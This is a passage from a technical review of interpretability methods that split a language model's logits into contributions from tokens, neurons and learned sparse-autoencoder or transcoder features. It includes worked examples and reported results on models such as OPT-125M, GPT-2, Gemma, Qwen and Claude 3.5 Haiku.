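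They calculated ΔLP for OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, at about 163 million pairs of context token and predicted token from CoNLL-2012, a collection of annotated news, conversation and other text. ΔLP correlated only weakly with two older measures of importance, attention weights and the size of the gradient. Unlike ΔLP, the gradient of log p(v) approaches zero as p(v) approaches 1, a known problem that makes every context token seem unimportant when the model is most certain.

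The model never runs without token k, so ΔLP measures the effect of subtracting that token's term, which may differ from the effect of deleting the token.

### Many sums are exact

The tangent line is only one way to divide a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron with the common activation function GELU receives 3 from one token and −2 from another, so its input is 1 and its output is 0.841. The slope of GELU at 1 is 1.083, so the tangent rule gives the tokens 3.25 and −2.17, and the remaining −0.24 goes to the bias.

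Alternatively, we can divide the neuron's output by its input and multiply each token's part by the result, 0.841. This gives the tokens 2.52 and −1.68 with nothing left over.

A third rule comes from contextual decomposition, the forerunner of these methods. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced it in 2018 for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The rule adds the inputs one after another, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The input 3 changes the output by 3.00 when added first, but by only 0.89 when added second.

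| Rule | Token that sends 3 | Token that sends −2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 | 0.84 |
| Output over input | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Average over orders | 1.94 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.84 |

All three splits are exact. The first two differ only in how they treat the intercept. We get the second row by starting from the tangent rule and dividing the intercept of −0.24 among the tokens in proportion to what each one sends. Dividing it equally would give 3.13 and −2.29, and the total would still be right.

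The rules can even give the same token's contribution opposite signs. If the tokens instead send −3 and 2, the input is −1 and the output is −0.159. GELU slopes slightly downwards there, so the tangent rule gives the first token +0.25 and the second −0.17. Output over input gives them −0.48 and +0.32. The choice of rule affects all 36,864 GELU neurons at every position in the smallest version of GPT-2.

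With ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the slope equals the output divided by the input, so the first two rules agree. The OPT models use ReLU, so the results for OPT-125M don't depend on the choice between these two rules, though they do depend on the other choices. For example, if two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to the input, averaging over orders assigns them 2 and −1, while the tangent rule assigns them 3 and −2.

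Multiplication causes a larger ambiguity. In many recent models, such as Llama 3, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a value. Suppose "fish" alone sets the gate to 2 and "lake" alone sets the value to 3, so the output is 6. If we freeze the gate, "lake" gets all 6, but if we freeze the value and divide the gate's output by its input, "fish" gets all 6.

Attention also multiplies weights by vectors. Every method in this section holds the attention weights fixed, so a token gets credit for what a head copies from it but not for directing the head's attention to other tokens, as "not" did in the earlier one-layer example.

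### ALTI-Logit and logit prisms

Ferrando and colleagues use a simpler way to trace contributions back to the input tokens. They start by writing the logit as a sum over layers, in which every attention layer adds a term for each position it reads. Their Logit method then adds up the terms for each position, as if position j always represented token j.

Their second method, ALTI-Logit, corrects for mixing between layers. An earlier technique, ALTI, estimates what share m_{j,s} of the stream at position j comes from input token s. The shares at each position sum to one. ALTI-Logit divides each attention term accordingly:

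contribution of s at layer l = Σ_j m_{j,s} · (contribution of position j at layer l)

In their example, a layer reads two positions, which add 10 and 4 logits to the candidate "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's stream and a quarter of the second's, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

The shares sum to one, so this step keeps the total exact. But a share is a single number that applies to every head, and different heads can read different things from the same stream. If half of the stream at "pond" comes from "fish", then "fish" gets half of whatever a head reads there, even if none of it came from "fish". Oh and Schuler avoid this by keeping a whole vector for each token, so that each head's matrix acts separately on the part from "fish".

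ALTI-Logit also doesn't divide the output of the feed-forward layers among the context tokens. Its token contributions sum to what the attention layers added to the final state. The feed-forward layers have separate terms, which Ferrando and colleagues break down by neuron. One neuron in GPT-2, for example, favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", and another favours plural nouns over singular ones after "these" or "those".

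*Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) lets the analyst choose how far back to trace the logits. A "prism" is the matrix that maps one component's output to the logits when the attention weights, normalisation scales and activations are held constant. Holding the activations constant amounts to the output-over-input rule. The residual stream, attention and feed-forward neurons each have a prism, and each prism can split the terms that another produced. The analyst can stop at a layer, head or neuron instead of listing every path through the network, since a deep model has far too many paths.

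Nguyễn applied the prisms to Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, on the prompt "The capital city of France is". Of the model's 18 attention layers, the fifteenth most favoured "Paris" over other capitals. In that layer, one head, which attended to the position of "France", produced most of this effect. The largest part of the head's contribution came directly from the input embedding of "France". The matrix for this path also turned the embeddings of eight other countries into high logits for their capitals.

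This path can work for another country, even though the frozen quantities came from a sentence about France, because it goes from the embedding through one head straight to the output. The only frozen quantities on it are an attention weight and two normalisation scales, which are single numbers that multiply every candidate's contribution equally. The order of the capitals therefore depends only on the embedding and on matrices that are the same in every context. A path through a feed-forward layer would include thousands of frozen activations, so we would not have the same reason to expect it to work for another country.

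The same example shows that a large contribution can have little net effect. Like GPT-2, Gemma-2B uses the same vectors for embeddings and outputs, so the last token's embedding strongly raises that token's own logit. The first attention layer contributes about the same amount in the opposite direction, and Nguyễn suggests that this cancels the embedding's contribution.

On the prompt "7+2=", one feed-forward layer clearly favoured "9", though none of its 16,384 neurons did so by much. One neuron raised the logit for "7", another lowered it, a third separated odd from even digits, and only their sum peaked at "9". Both examples use single prompts, apart from the test with other countries.

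### Equivalent linear maps for recent open models

Work on equivalent linear maps has produced exact splits of this kind for larger models than any other work has. Arcadia Science (2025) traces the idea to simple networks with ReLU activations and no biases. Around any input, such a network is a linear function, so its matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) times the input gives exactly the output. Researchers later extended this to networks that generate images.

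A transformer doesn't have this property. For the GELU neuron above, the derivative times the input is 1.083 instead of 0.841, because the product leaves out the intercept. Normalisation is worse, because scaling a vector by a positive number doesn't change its normalised version, so the derivative times the input is zero.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, solves this by changing what counts as a variable. Every operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. The method holds A(x) constant while taking derivatives, which software for training neural networks allows with a command called "detach". This gives one matrix J_k for each input token, and

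y = Σ_k J_k · x_k

where x_k is the embedding of token k and y is the vector that the model turns into logits. There is no bias term, because the method works with models whose linear layers and normalisations add no constants. For GELU and similar functions, holding A(x) constant is again the output-over-input rule. For the gated neurons in Llama 3, Golden freezes the gate, so all the credit goes to the tokens that supply the value.

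| | Models and precision | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Published version | Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 14 billion parameters, double precision | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Earlier version | Several families, single precision | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Earlier version | Several families, half precision | about 10⁻³ |

The earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), also includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, compressed to four bits per weight. Computing the full set of matrices for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 seconds in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. For longer texts, Golden computes only the strongest directions in each matrix. This worked for inputs of up to 100 tokens with 16 directions and more than 400 tokens with one.

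Computing the token contributions doesn't require the matrices themselves. The contribution of token k to the logit of v is u_v · (J_k x_k), which equals the dot product of x_k and the gradient of that logit with respect to x_k, with A(x) held constant. One backward pass, the operation used to compute gradients in training, gives these gradients for all the tokens at once.

Golden focuses more on the matrices themselves, which have very low rank. Across 100 short phrases, the "stable rank" of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in a Qwen model and 1.06 in a Llama model. This measure divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them, so a value near 1 means that one direction accounts for nearly all of that sum. The strongest output directions correspond to plausible next tokens, such as "most" and "first" after "The bridge out of Marin is the" in the smaller Llama.

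### An identity at one input

An error of 10⁻¹³ is close to the limit of double precision, which shows that the algebra and the code are right. Every rule in the GELU table would reach the same accuracy if applied throughout the network, so the small error can't show that the terms are the right ones.

The equation constrains the matrices even less than the contributions, because it involves J_k only through its product with a single vector, x_k. Infinitely many other matrices give the same product, including a rank-1 matrix that projects onto x_k and returns J_k x_k. The low rank that Golden measured therefore depends on both the model and the choice of what to freeze.

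The guarantee also holds only for the input used to compute the split. Golden notes that the matrices differ for every sequence and change drastically even a short distance away in embedding space.

Golden uses the matrices outside their original context as evidence that they capture meaning. He takes a matrix from a middle layer while the model processes "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixes the result into the same layer. Qwen 3 then continues "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He presents three such examples as pilot results. They show that the matrix contains a direction that promotes the bridge. But a matrix of nearly rank 1 produces nearly the same direction for any input, so adding a fixed vector might work just as well.

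### Which words got the credit in OPT-125M

Oh and Schuler used their split to study which kinds of context words a language model relies on. Their results are from 2023 and a very small model, but they are among the few that compare exact token contributions with linguistic annotations at scale.

For each of 162,882 predicted words in CoNLL-2012, they took the context word with the highest ΔLP, then fitted a single regression to these scores. They started with three basic predictors: the position in the text, the distance between the two words and the log-probability of the predicted word. They then added four more, choosing at each step the one that most improved the fit.

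| Predictor, in the order added | Gain in log-likelihood | Effect of one standard deviation on ΔLP |
|---|---|---|
| PMI as neighbouring words | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| PMI within the same document | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Grammatical dependency between the words | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Reference to the same entity (coreference) | 26 | 0.12 |

The two association measures came from counts in a large news corpus, and pairs such as "wedding" and "groom" or "medical" and "hospital" score highly on them. Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on such associations, followed by syntax and then coreference.

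The gains overstate the gap between association and syntax because they depend on the order in which the predictors are added. Words in a grammatical relation are often associated as well, and the gain from this overlap is counted under whichever predictor is added first. The t-values of the final regression, which allow a fairer comparison, imply that leaving out one predictor alone would reduce the total gain by about 2,500 for neighbouring words, 2,700 for documents, 2,000 for dependencies and 26 for coreference. By this measure, syntax matters nearly as much as either kind of association. Coreference adds almost nothing by either measure.

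In the regression, words further back had higher scores. The selection of the data may explain part of this, because a distant word is included only if it scores higher than every nearer word.

Oh and Schuler also tested whether the words with the highest ΔLP were the ones a linguist would pick. If a word had n grammatical relations to earlier words in its sentence, they took the n words with the highest ΔLP and compared them with a random choice from the same sentence. For coreference, they took the one word in the context with the highest ΔLP and compared it with the most recent word of the same part of speech.

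| Relation | Correct by ΔLP | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All grammatical dependencies | 56.2% | 29.2% |
| Adjective and noun | 82.6% | 36.0% |
| Compound noun | 80.4% | 39.6% |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4% | 22.0% |
| Determiner and noun | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| All coreference | 38.2% | 28.7% |
| Earlier mention of a singular proper noun | 61.2% | 23.2% |
| Antecedent of a personal pronoun | 26.6% | 36.8% |
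| Antecedent of a possessive pronoun | 23.3% | 36.5% |

Adjectives and compounds, which did best, also have by far the strongest associations between neighbouring words. This fits the idea that the apparent knowledge of syntax is partly word association. Direct objects don't fit it, since they did well despite an average PMI below 1.

Much of the success on proper nouns comes from repetition. In 69% of the cases with a singular proper noun, the same noun had already appeared, and the earlier copy contributes a lot to predicting the later one.

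Pronouns fell below the baseline, possibly because the model predicts "she" without much help from its antecedent. Another possible reason is that ΔLP compares "she" with the whole vocabulary, and how likely a pronoun is at a given point in a sentence depends mostly on things other than whom it refers to. An antecedent that only decides between "she" and "he" may therefore get a low score even if the model uses it correctly.

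### How ALTI-Logit did on grammatical evidence

Ferrando and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting log-odds. Each of their test sentences has a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Karla could listen to". A rule identifies the evidence for the correct one, here "Karla". They rank the context words by their contribution to the log-odds and take the reciprocal of the highest-ranked evidence word's rank. The average over all sentences is 1 if an evidence word always ranks first.

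They compared ALTI-Logit with the Logit method, with deleting one token at a time, and with the size of the gradient. The sentences came from BLiMP and from two sets with longer sentences. One tests agreement between a subject and a distant verb. The other has sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", which should continue with "Evelyn". These are the scores for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

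| Evidence | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Deletion | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Karla" for "herself" | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Subject, about 16 tokens before its verb | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| "Evelyn" as the recipient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| "That" in "that smooth horse" | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| "Hated" in "hated by the teachers" | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
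| "Even" in "Even Danielle also leaves" | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The first row suggests that part of the trouble with pronouns in OPT-125M came from the measure. When the only alternative is the wrong gender, the antecedent nearly always ranks first. But the test is also much easier, because the sentences are short and the antecedent is one of only a few words, so even a random order scores 0.68.

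Ferrando and colleagues report that their two methods consistently align better with the evidence than the alternatives. This holds for the averages over each group of tests, but not for every test. Tracking the mixing between layers helps most when the evidence is far away, as with distant subjects. It reduces alignment for determiners close to the noun, perhaps because it assigns part of the determiner's contribution to earlier words. In the last two rows, the gradient does best. In the smallest GPT-2, ALTI-Logit scores 0.42 on the "even" sentences, below the 0.60 of a random order.

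A high score means an explanation agrees with the rule, but the model may be relying on something else. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences for this reason. In "Many people have", either "many" or "people" is enough to choose the plural verb, so neither word is clearly the right answer. They also found that the evidence words contributed less when the model preferred the wrong continuation, which is some indication that the contributions reflect what the model relies on.

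Ferrando and colleagues compared their method most directly with human judgement in translation. People had marked which German and English words correspond in 508 sentence pairs. Ferrando and colleagues matched each English word to the German word that added most to its logit in one layer of a translation model. On a standard measure of alignment error, this method scored 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for matching by attention weights. In a larger multilingual model, the errors were 27.3% and 96.4%. Both methods use the same attention weights, but the contribution also depends on the vector that each weight multiplies and how well that vector matches the English word's output vector.

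## Splitting logits by learned features

The splits in the last section credit context words one at a time, which works badly when a prediction depends on what several words mean together. When "fish" set a neuron's gate and "lake" set its value, the output came from the combination, and which word got the credit depended on the rule used. Candidate tokens also don't match meanings one to one. "Bug" has the same output vector whether it means an insect or a software fault, while the English and Chinese words for London have separate ones. Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units than tokens.

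### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. For a residual stream vector x, it computes

a_f = σ(x · e_f + t_f)

x = b + Σ_f a_f · d_f + ε

The encoder vector e_f and the constant t_f determine when feature f is active. The function σ sets the activation a_f to zero for most features on any given input. The decoder vector d_f is the direction that an active feature contributes, b is a constant vector, and the error ε is what the sum leaves out. Training keeps the error small while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The dictionary is the full set of directions, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions.

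Suppose x is the stream after the last layer. We hold the scale of the final normalisation at its observed value and apply it, along with the learned gains, to b, every d_f and ε. Then

logit(v) = b · u_v + Σ_f a_f (d_f · u_v) + ε · u_v

This is the general formula from the first section with an extra term for the error. Without that term, the sum is only approximate.

The final state in the fish and bird example is (0.75, 0.25). Suppose a dictionary has the features "animal", with vector (1, 1) and activation 0.4, and "water", with vector (1, 0) and activation 0.3. Their weighted sum is (0.70, 0.40), so the error is (0.05, −0.15).

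| Candidate | Animal | Water | Error | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swim | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| float | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 1.45 |
| fly | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

The error has 4% of the squared length of the final state, but without it "float" would have a higher logit than "swim", 1.42 to 1.40. An autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well and still get the top token wrong, because a small error can reverse the order of two tokens whose logits are close.

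For a dictionary trained on an earlier layer, the formula gives only a feature's direct contribution to the logit. Later layers also take the feature as input and may change the logit as a result.

### The logit lens

The inner products d_f · u_v for all tokens v show which tokens a feature promotes and which it suppresses. Taking a direction's inner products with the output vectors is called the logit lens. The blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced it for whole states, applying the final normalisation to the stream at a middle layer and computing logits from the result, skipping the remaining layers.

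*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens to Ministral, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". In the early layers the top tokens are unrelated to the sentence, such as "Arias" and "Nobody". From layer 19 the top token is "city", and from layer 25 it is nearly always "Paris". The early tokens may be weak evidence of what the model represents in those layers, since the lens works only if a state already uses the directions that the output vectors read.

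### What switches a feature on and what it promotes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study features through the model's weights alone, without running it on text. They make two lists of tokens for each feature:

- The input list ranks tokens by the inner product of their embeddings with the encoder vector e_f. Tokens at the top should tend to switch the feature on.
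- The output list ranks tokens by the logit lens of the decoder vector d_f. These are the tokens that the feature directly promotes when it is active.

One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, for instance, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes "trusted" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", so its direct contribution does little to favor "trusted" over words with the opposite meaning.

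Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the top ten tokens in a list have similar spellings and embeddings, and if the scores concentrate on a few tokens. By this definition, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B have a semantic output list, though the figure rises to 50% with loose thresholds and falls to 10% with strict ones. The pattern across layers depends less on the thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, semantic input lists are common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model, while semantic output lists start near zero and reach over 50% in the last layer. The logit lens therefore reveals little about early features in Llama, many of which respond to particular input tokens. In Gemma, which uses the same vectors for embeddings and outputs, both lists are most often semantic in the first and last layers.

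To test the output lists, Liu and Deng took up to 100 semantic features per layer and found the text on which each was most active. They subtracted the feature's term a_f · d_f from the stream, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the logit of the top token on the feature's list. For comparison, they did the same with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. The table gives the median size of the change in logits for some layers.

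| Model and layer | Semantic feature | Comparison feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

Across all 16 tests, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. So the lists pick out tokens that the features affect, but this is a weak test, because both features are scored on a token chosen for the semantic one, and few other features would have much effect on that token. The table also gives absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether the logit fell, as expected from the list, or whether it changed by the amount the formula gives. The input lists remain untested, because turning a feature off doesn't show which inputs activate it.

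### Splitting the output vectors instead

A sum over context features still scores one token at a time. The Sparse Readout Prism, the method of He and colleagues, breaks up the candidates by training a sparse autoencoder on the output vectors themselves. Each output vector becomes

u_v = μ + Σ_i z_{v,i} · g_i + r_v

Here μ is the average output vector, g_i is a learned direction (a candidate feature), z_{v,i} is the weight of that direction in token v, and r_v is the residual. In the main experiments, each token uses at most 256 candidate features from a dictionary, which contains 65,536 for the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters. Training penalises the squared error of the vectors, and it also penalises errors in the logit of the model's top token on English text.

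For the log-odds between v and w, the average μ cancels:

h · (u_v − u_w) = Σ_i (z_{v,i} − z_{w,i}) (h · g_i) + h · (r_v − r_w)

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", this Qwen model gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The candidate features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the residual contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features whose top tokens include "defect", "crash" and "debug". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", the logit for "bug" is 7.7 higher than the logit for "error". The features, including ones for mosquitoes and bees, contribute 6.2 of this difference. The weights z of "bug" are the same in both sentences, and the contributions differ only because the final state h matches different features.

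### How well the candidate features fit

He and colleagues used 8,009 log-odds from six models to compare the method with simpler ways of rebuilding output vectors. They left out the residual because including it would make every method exact.

| Method | Correct sign | Median relative error | Correct sign and error below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Readout Prism | 92.6% | 10.1% | 76.5% |
| Regression on the 128 nearest output vectors | 85.8% | 28.9% | 62.6% |
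| Dictionary of cluster centres (k-means) | 83.9% | 36.4% | 58.8% |
| 256 principal components | 77.8% | 75.4% | 25.2% |

The learned features clearly do best, but their average error is about 0.7 logits whether the candidates are close or far apart. As in the small example above, this error matters most when the candidates' logits are nearly equal. Only 23% of cases in the group with the smallest log-odds meet the standard in the last column, compared with 97% in the group with the largest.

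Reconstructing the output vectors more accurately doesn't guarantee better predictions. For Gemma-4-E2B, He and colleagues doubled both the width of the dictionary and the number of features per token. The dictionary then explained 83% of the variation in the output vectors, up from 71%. But when they replaced the output vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept its original top token in only 33% of cases, down from 62%.

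The sums are also less sparse than the plots make them look. In the six models, it typically takes 65 to 107 features to reach 80% of the total size of all contributions to a score, so a plot with a dozen bars omits many features that contribute.

Labels are another source of error. A language model drafted them from each feature's top tokens, and one researcher checked the 99 labels in a set of plots. The researcher rated 85 as readable and 14 as describing only the form of a token, such as a capital letter. Only 66 of the features were relevant to interpreting the plot and also had a contribution of the expected sign. GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only the top tokens, agreed with the researcher's ratings 82% of the time. These features came from selected examples, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

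The features are more convincing as a way to tell word senses apart. He et al. used contexts in which people had marked the intended sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bug". For each sense, they picked eight candidate features from training examples, then chose the sense whose features contributed most to the word's logit in a new context. This method was right 90% of the time for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A classifier that used the whole final state reached 96%, so a few features' contributions retain most of the information about which sense the context supports.

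He and colleagues also removed each feature's direction from the final state and recomputed the scores. The contributions tracked the changes well, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.93, but in the Qwen models the changes were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the contributions because the directions overlap. In the small example, subtracting the term for "water", 0.3 · (1, 0), lowers the logit of "swim" by 0.60, which is its contribution. Removing everything along (1, 0) lowers it by 1.50, because "animal" and the error also lie partly in that direction.

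### Comparing predictions in two languages

Candidate features can reveal similarities between predictions of different tokens. He and colleagues used these features to study fitted lenses, which pass a middle-layer state through a learned map before scoring it with the output vectors. In one type, the Jacobian lens, the map is the average of the model's derivatives over a set of texts. They fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral on either 100 English or 100 Chinese texts and compared the lenses' top tokens on the same 80 prompts.

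Depending on the layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64 to 100% of the prompts. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10%. The language of the top token therefore depends partly on the lens, which makes it poor evidence about the language in which a model represents an idea.

The same feature often contributes most to the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens, even when those tokens differ. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens for a Qwen model gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for it, but the same candidate feature contributed most to both. Across all cases where the two lenses gave different tokens, the largest feature was the same 44% of the time in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral.

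Sharing features across tokens can also help with editing. In the smaller Qwen model, He and colleagues used five swear words to select features, then subtracted those features from the final state. In all 23 cases where the model had ranked a swear word outside those five above an alternative, the edit reversed the ranking. Lowering the logits of the five words reversed none of them. But in two other Qwen models, subtracting the five words' average output vector worked better than subtracting features.

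### A table of similarities between features

We can combine the two kinds of dictionary by substituting both sums into the logit:

logit(v) = Σ_f Σ_i a_f · z_{v,i} · (d_f · g_i) + remainder

The remainder contains every product that involves b, ε, μ or r_v. The inner products d_f · g_i form a table with a row for each context feature and a column for each candidate feature. The activations a_f determine which rows apply in a given context, and the weights z_{v,i} determine which columns apply to a given candidate. The entries are the same in every context, apart from the frozen normalisation scale, which multiplies the whole table.

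In the small example, the candidate features are "moves in water", with vector (2, 0), and "moves in air", with vector (0, 2). "Float" has a weight of 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second.

| | Moves in water | Moves in air |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2 | 2 |
| Water | 2 | 0 |

"Animal" has activation 0.4, so it contributes 0.4 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.88 to the logit of "float", as before. A real logit has many more terms. With 100 active context features and 256 candidate features, it is a sum of 25,600 products plus the remainder.

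This table follows from the algebra and is not a result of He and colleagues, who split only the output vectors by features. Their closest example to such a table divides the final state by layer. After "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", Qwen's logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". The last layer adds a net 0.7 to this difference. Its candidate features for verifying and checking add 3.5, but other features, such as those for "assume", cancel most of that.

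### Tracing features back to words

A large contribution from a feature at the last position doesn't show which context words activated the feature. To find those words, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use attribution graphs, a method developed at Anthropic.

The method uses transcoders, which take the input of a feed-forward layer and predict that layer's output as a sum of learned directions, whereas autoencoders reconstruct their own input. A transcoder's features can therefore replace the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.

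For a given prompt, they build the graph as follows:

1. They run the model and record its attention weights and normalisation scales, which they then hold fixed.
2. They replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features. The difference from each layer's true output becomes an error node, which restores the exact values.
3. They draw an edge from each active feature, token embedding and error node to every later feature or logit that it affects. The edge from s to t has the value a_s · w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} sums over all the paths through residual connections and attention heads.
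4. They remove nodes with little influence on the logit, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten.

The weights of the edges into a logit add up to the logit, apart from constants. The weights of the edges into a feature likewise add up to the input to its activation function, so we can trace a logit back to features, then to earlier features, and eventually to tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there.

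Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph for this completion has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features for saying its first letter in the right place, and these activate features for saying "DAG", which raise the logit for "DAG". The features for each word also contribute directly through attention heads. To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word at a time. This suppressed the features for saying that word's initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed the features for saying "DA".

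"National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the method holds fixed.

### How complete the graphs are

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. The completeness score is the average share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of the influence on the logit that traces all the way back to tokens. Suppose 90% of a logit's input comes from features and 10% from errors, and the features' own inputs from tokens and errors divide the same way. Completeness is then 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because errors accumulate along a path.

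For another acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes has a completeness of 0.87. Default pruning leaves 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, because the removed nodes count as errors. So even for a simple task, a graph small enough to read leaves out a sizeable part of the computation. On one unusual prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

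The error nodes make the graph exact for the prompt, but they don't show that the features work the way the model does. Without error nodes, and with attention free to change, the 18-layer model with transcoder features chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the original model and the error-corrected version respond to changes in their internal states. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged quickly over further layers.

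### Explaining the attention patterns

With attention fixed, some graphs leave out the most interesting step, which is why the model attended to a particular token. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct.

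Ameisen and colleagues suggest splitting the attention scores as well. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a head's score for a pair of positions becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at each position, plus terms for errors and constants. Leaving out normalisation, the pair f and g contributes

a_f · a_g · (d_f W_Q) · (d_g W_K) / √m

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and m is the length of its query vectors. With 100 active features at each position, this gives 10,000 pairs for every head and pair of positions.

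Liu and Deng later computed such scores for pairs of features in whole dictionaries, using the weights of the next attention layer. They looked for features that, as queries, direct nearly all their attention to a few other features, and for features that, as keys, attract strong attention. Switching off the query features on real text typically affected attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a comparison feature. For the key features, the effect was typically 9 to 37 times as large as for a comparison feature.

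This shows which features direct attention in the next layer, but Liu and Deng do not trace the changes in attention through to a logit. Their results suggest that a sum of direct contributions misses an important group of features. In Gemma, features without a semantic output list tended to have higher attention scores than those with one, so a feature that promotes no particular token may still affect which words the model attends to.

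### Different dictionaries split the same logit differently

As the fish and bird example showed, different sets of features can give the same logits with different contributions. In practice, training can produce different sets even from identical data. When He and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the output vectors of one Qwen model, changing only the random seed, the best-matching directions in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.34. Larger groups of tokens were more stable. They pooled the top tokens of the features that most favoured one candidate over another, such as "bug" over "insect", and identified the tokens shared by two of the runs. The third run recovered about 75% of these, while a method based on nearest neighbours recovered 49%. The total contribution of several related features is therefore more likely to persist after retraining than the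 contribution of any single one.

Larger dictionaries also tend to divide features more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature active on all twelve, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. If one dictionary has a single feature for "during" and another has five for different contexts, the second dictionary's features will make smaller or different contributions to the same prediction. Ameisen and colleagues usually group such features by hand, which makes graphs easier to read but requires another choice by the analyst.

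The graph also depends on the type of dictionary. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gives a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combines these into features in the first layer. Its graph is simpler, but it hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other, which may be how the model works. Duan (2026) found in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that a feature's effects also vary across contexts, and that predictions of which features have the cleanest effects become less reliable when the dictionary changes from 32,000 features to 128,000.

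Lower reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary is the right one, because the error depends on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling the coordinates as described earlier leaves every logit unchanged but gives errors along a stretched coordinate more weight. Training on the rescaled vectors can therefore produce a different dictionary, even though the model's predictions are the same.

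## When a contribution is not a cause

A contribution describes how the model computed its logits in one run. Often we instead want to know what the model would have predicted without a certain word.

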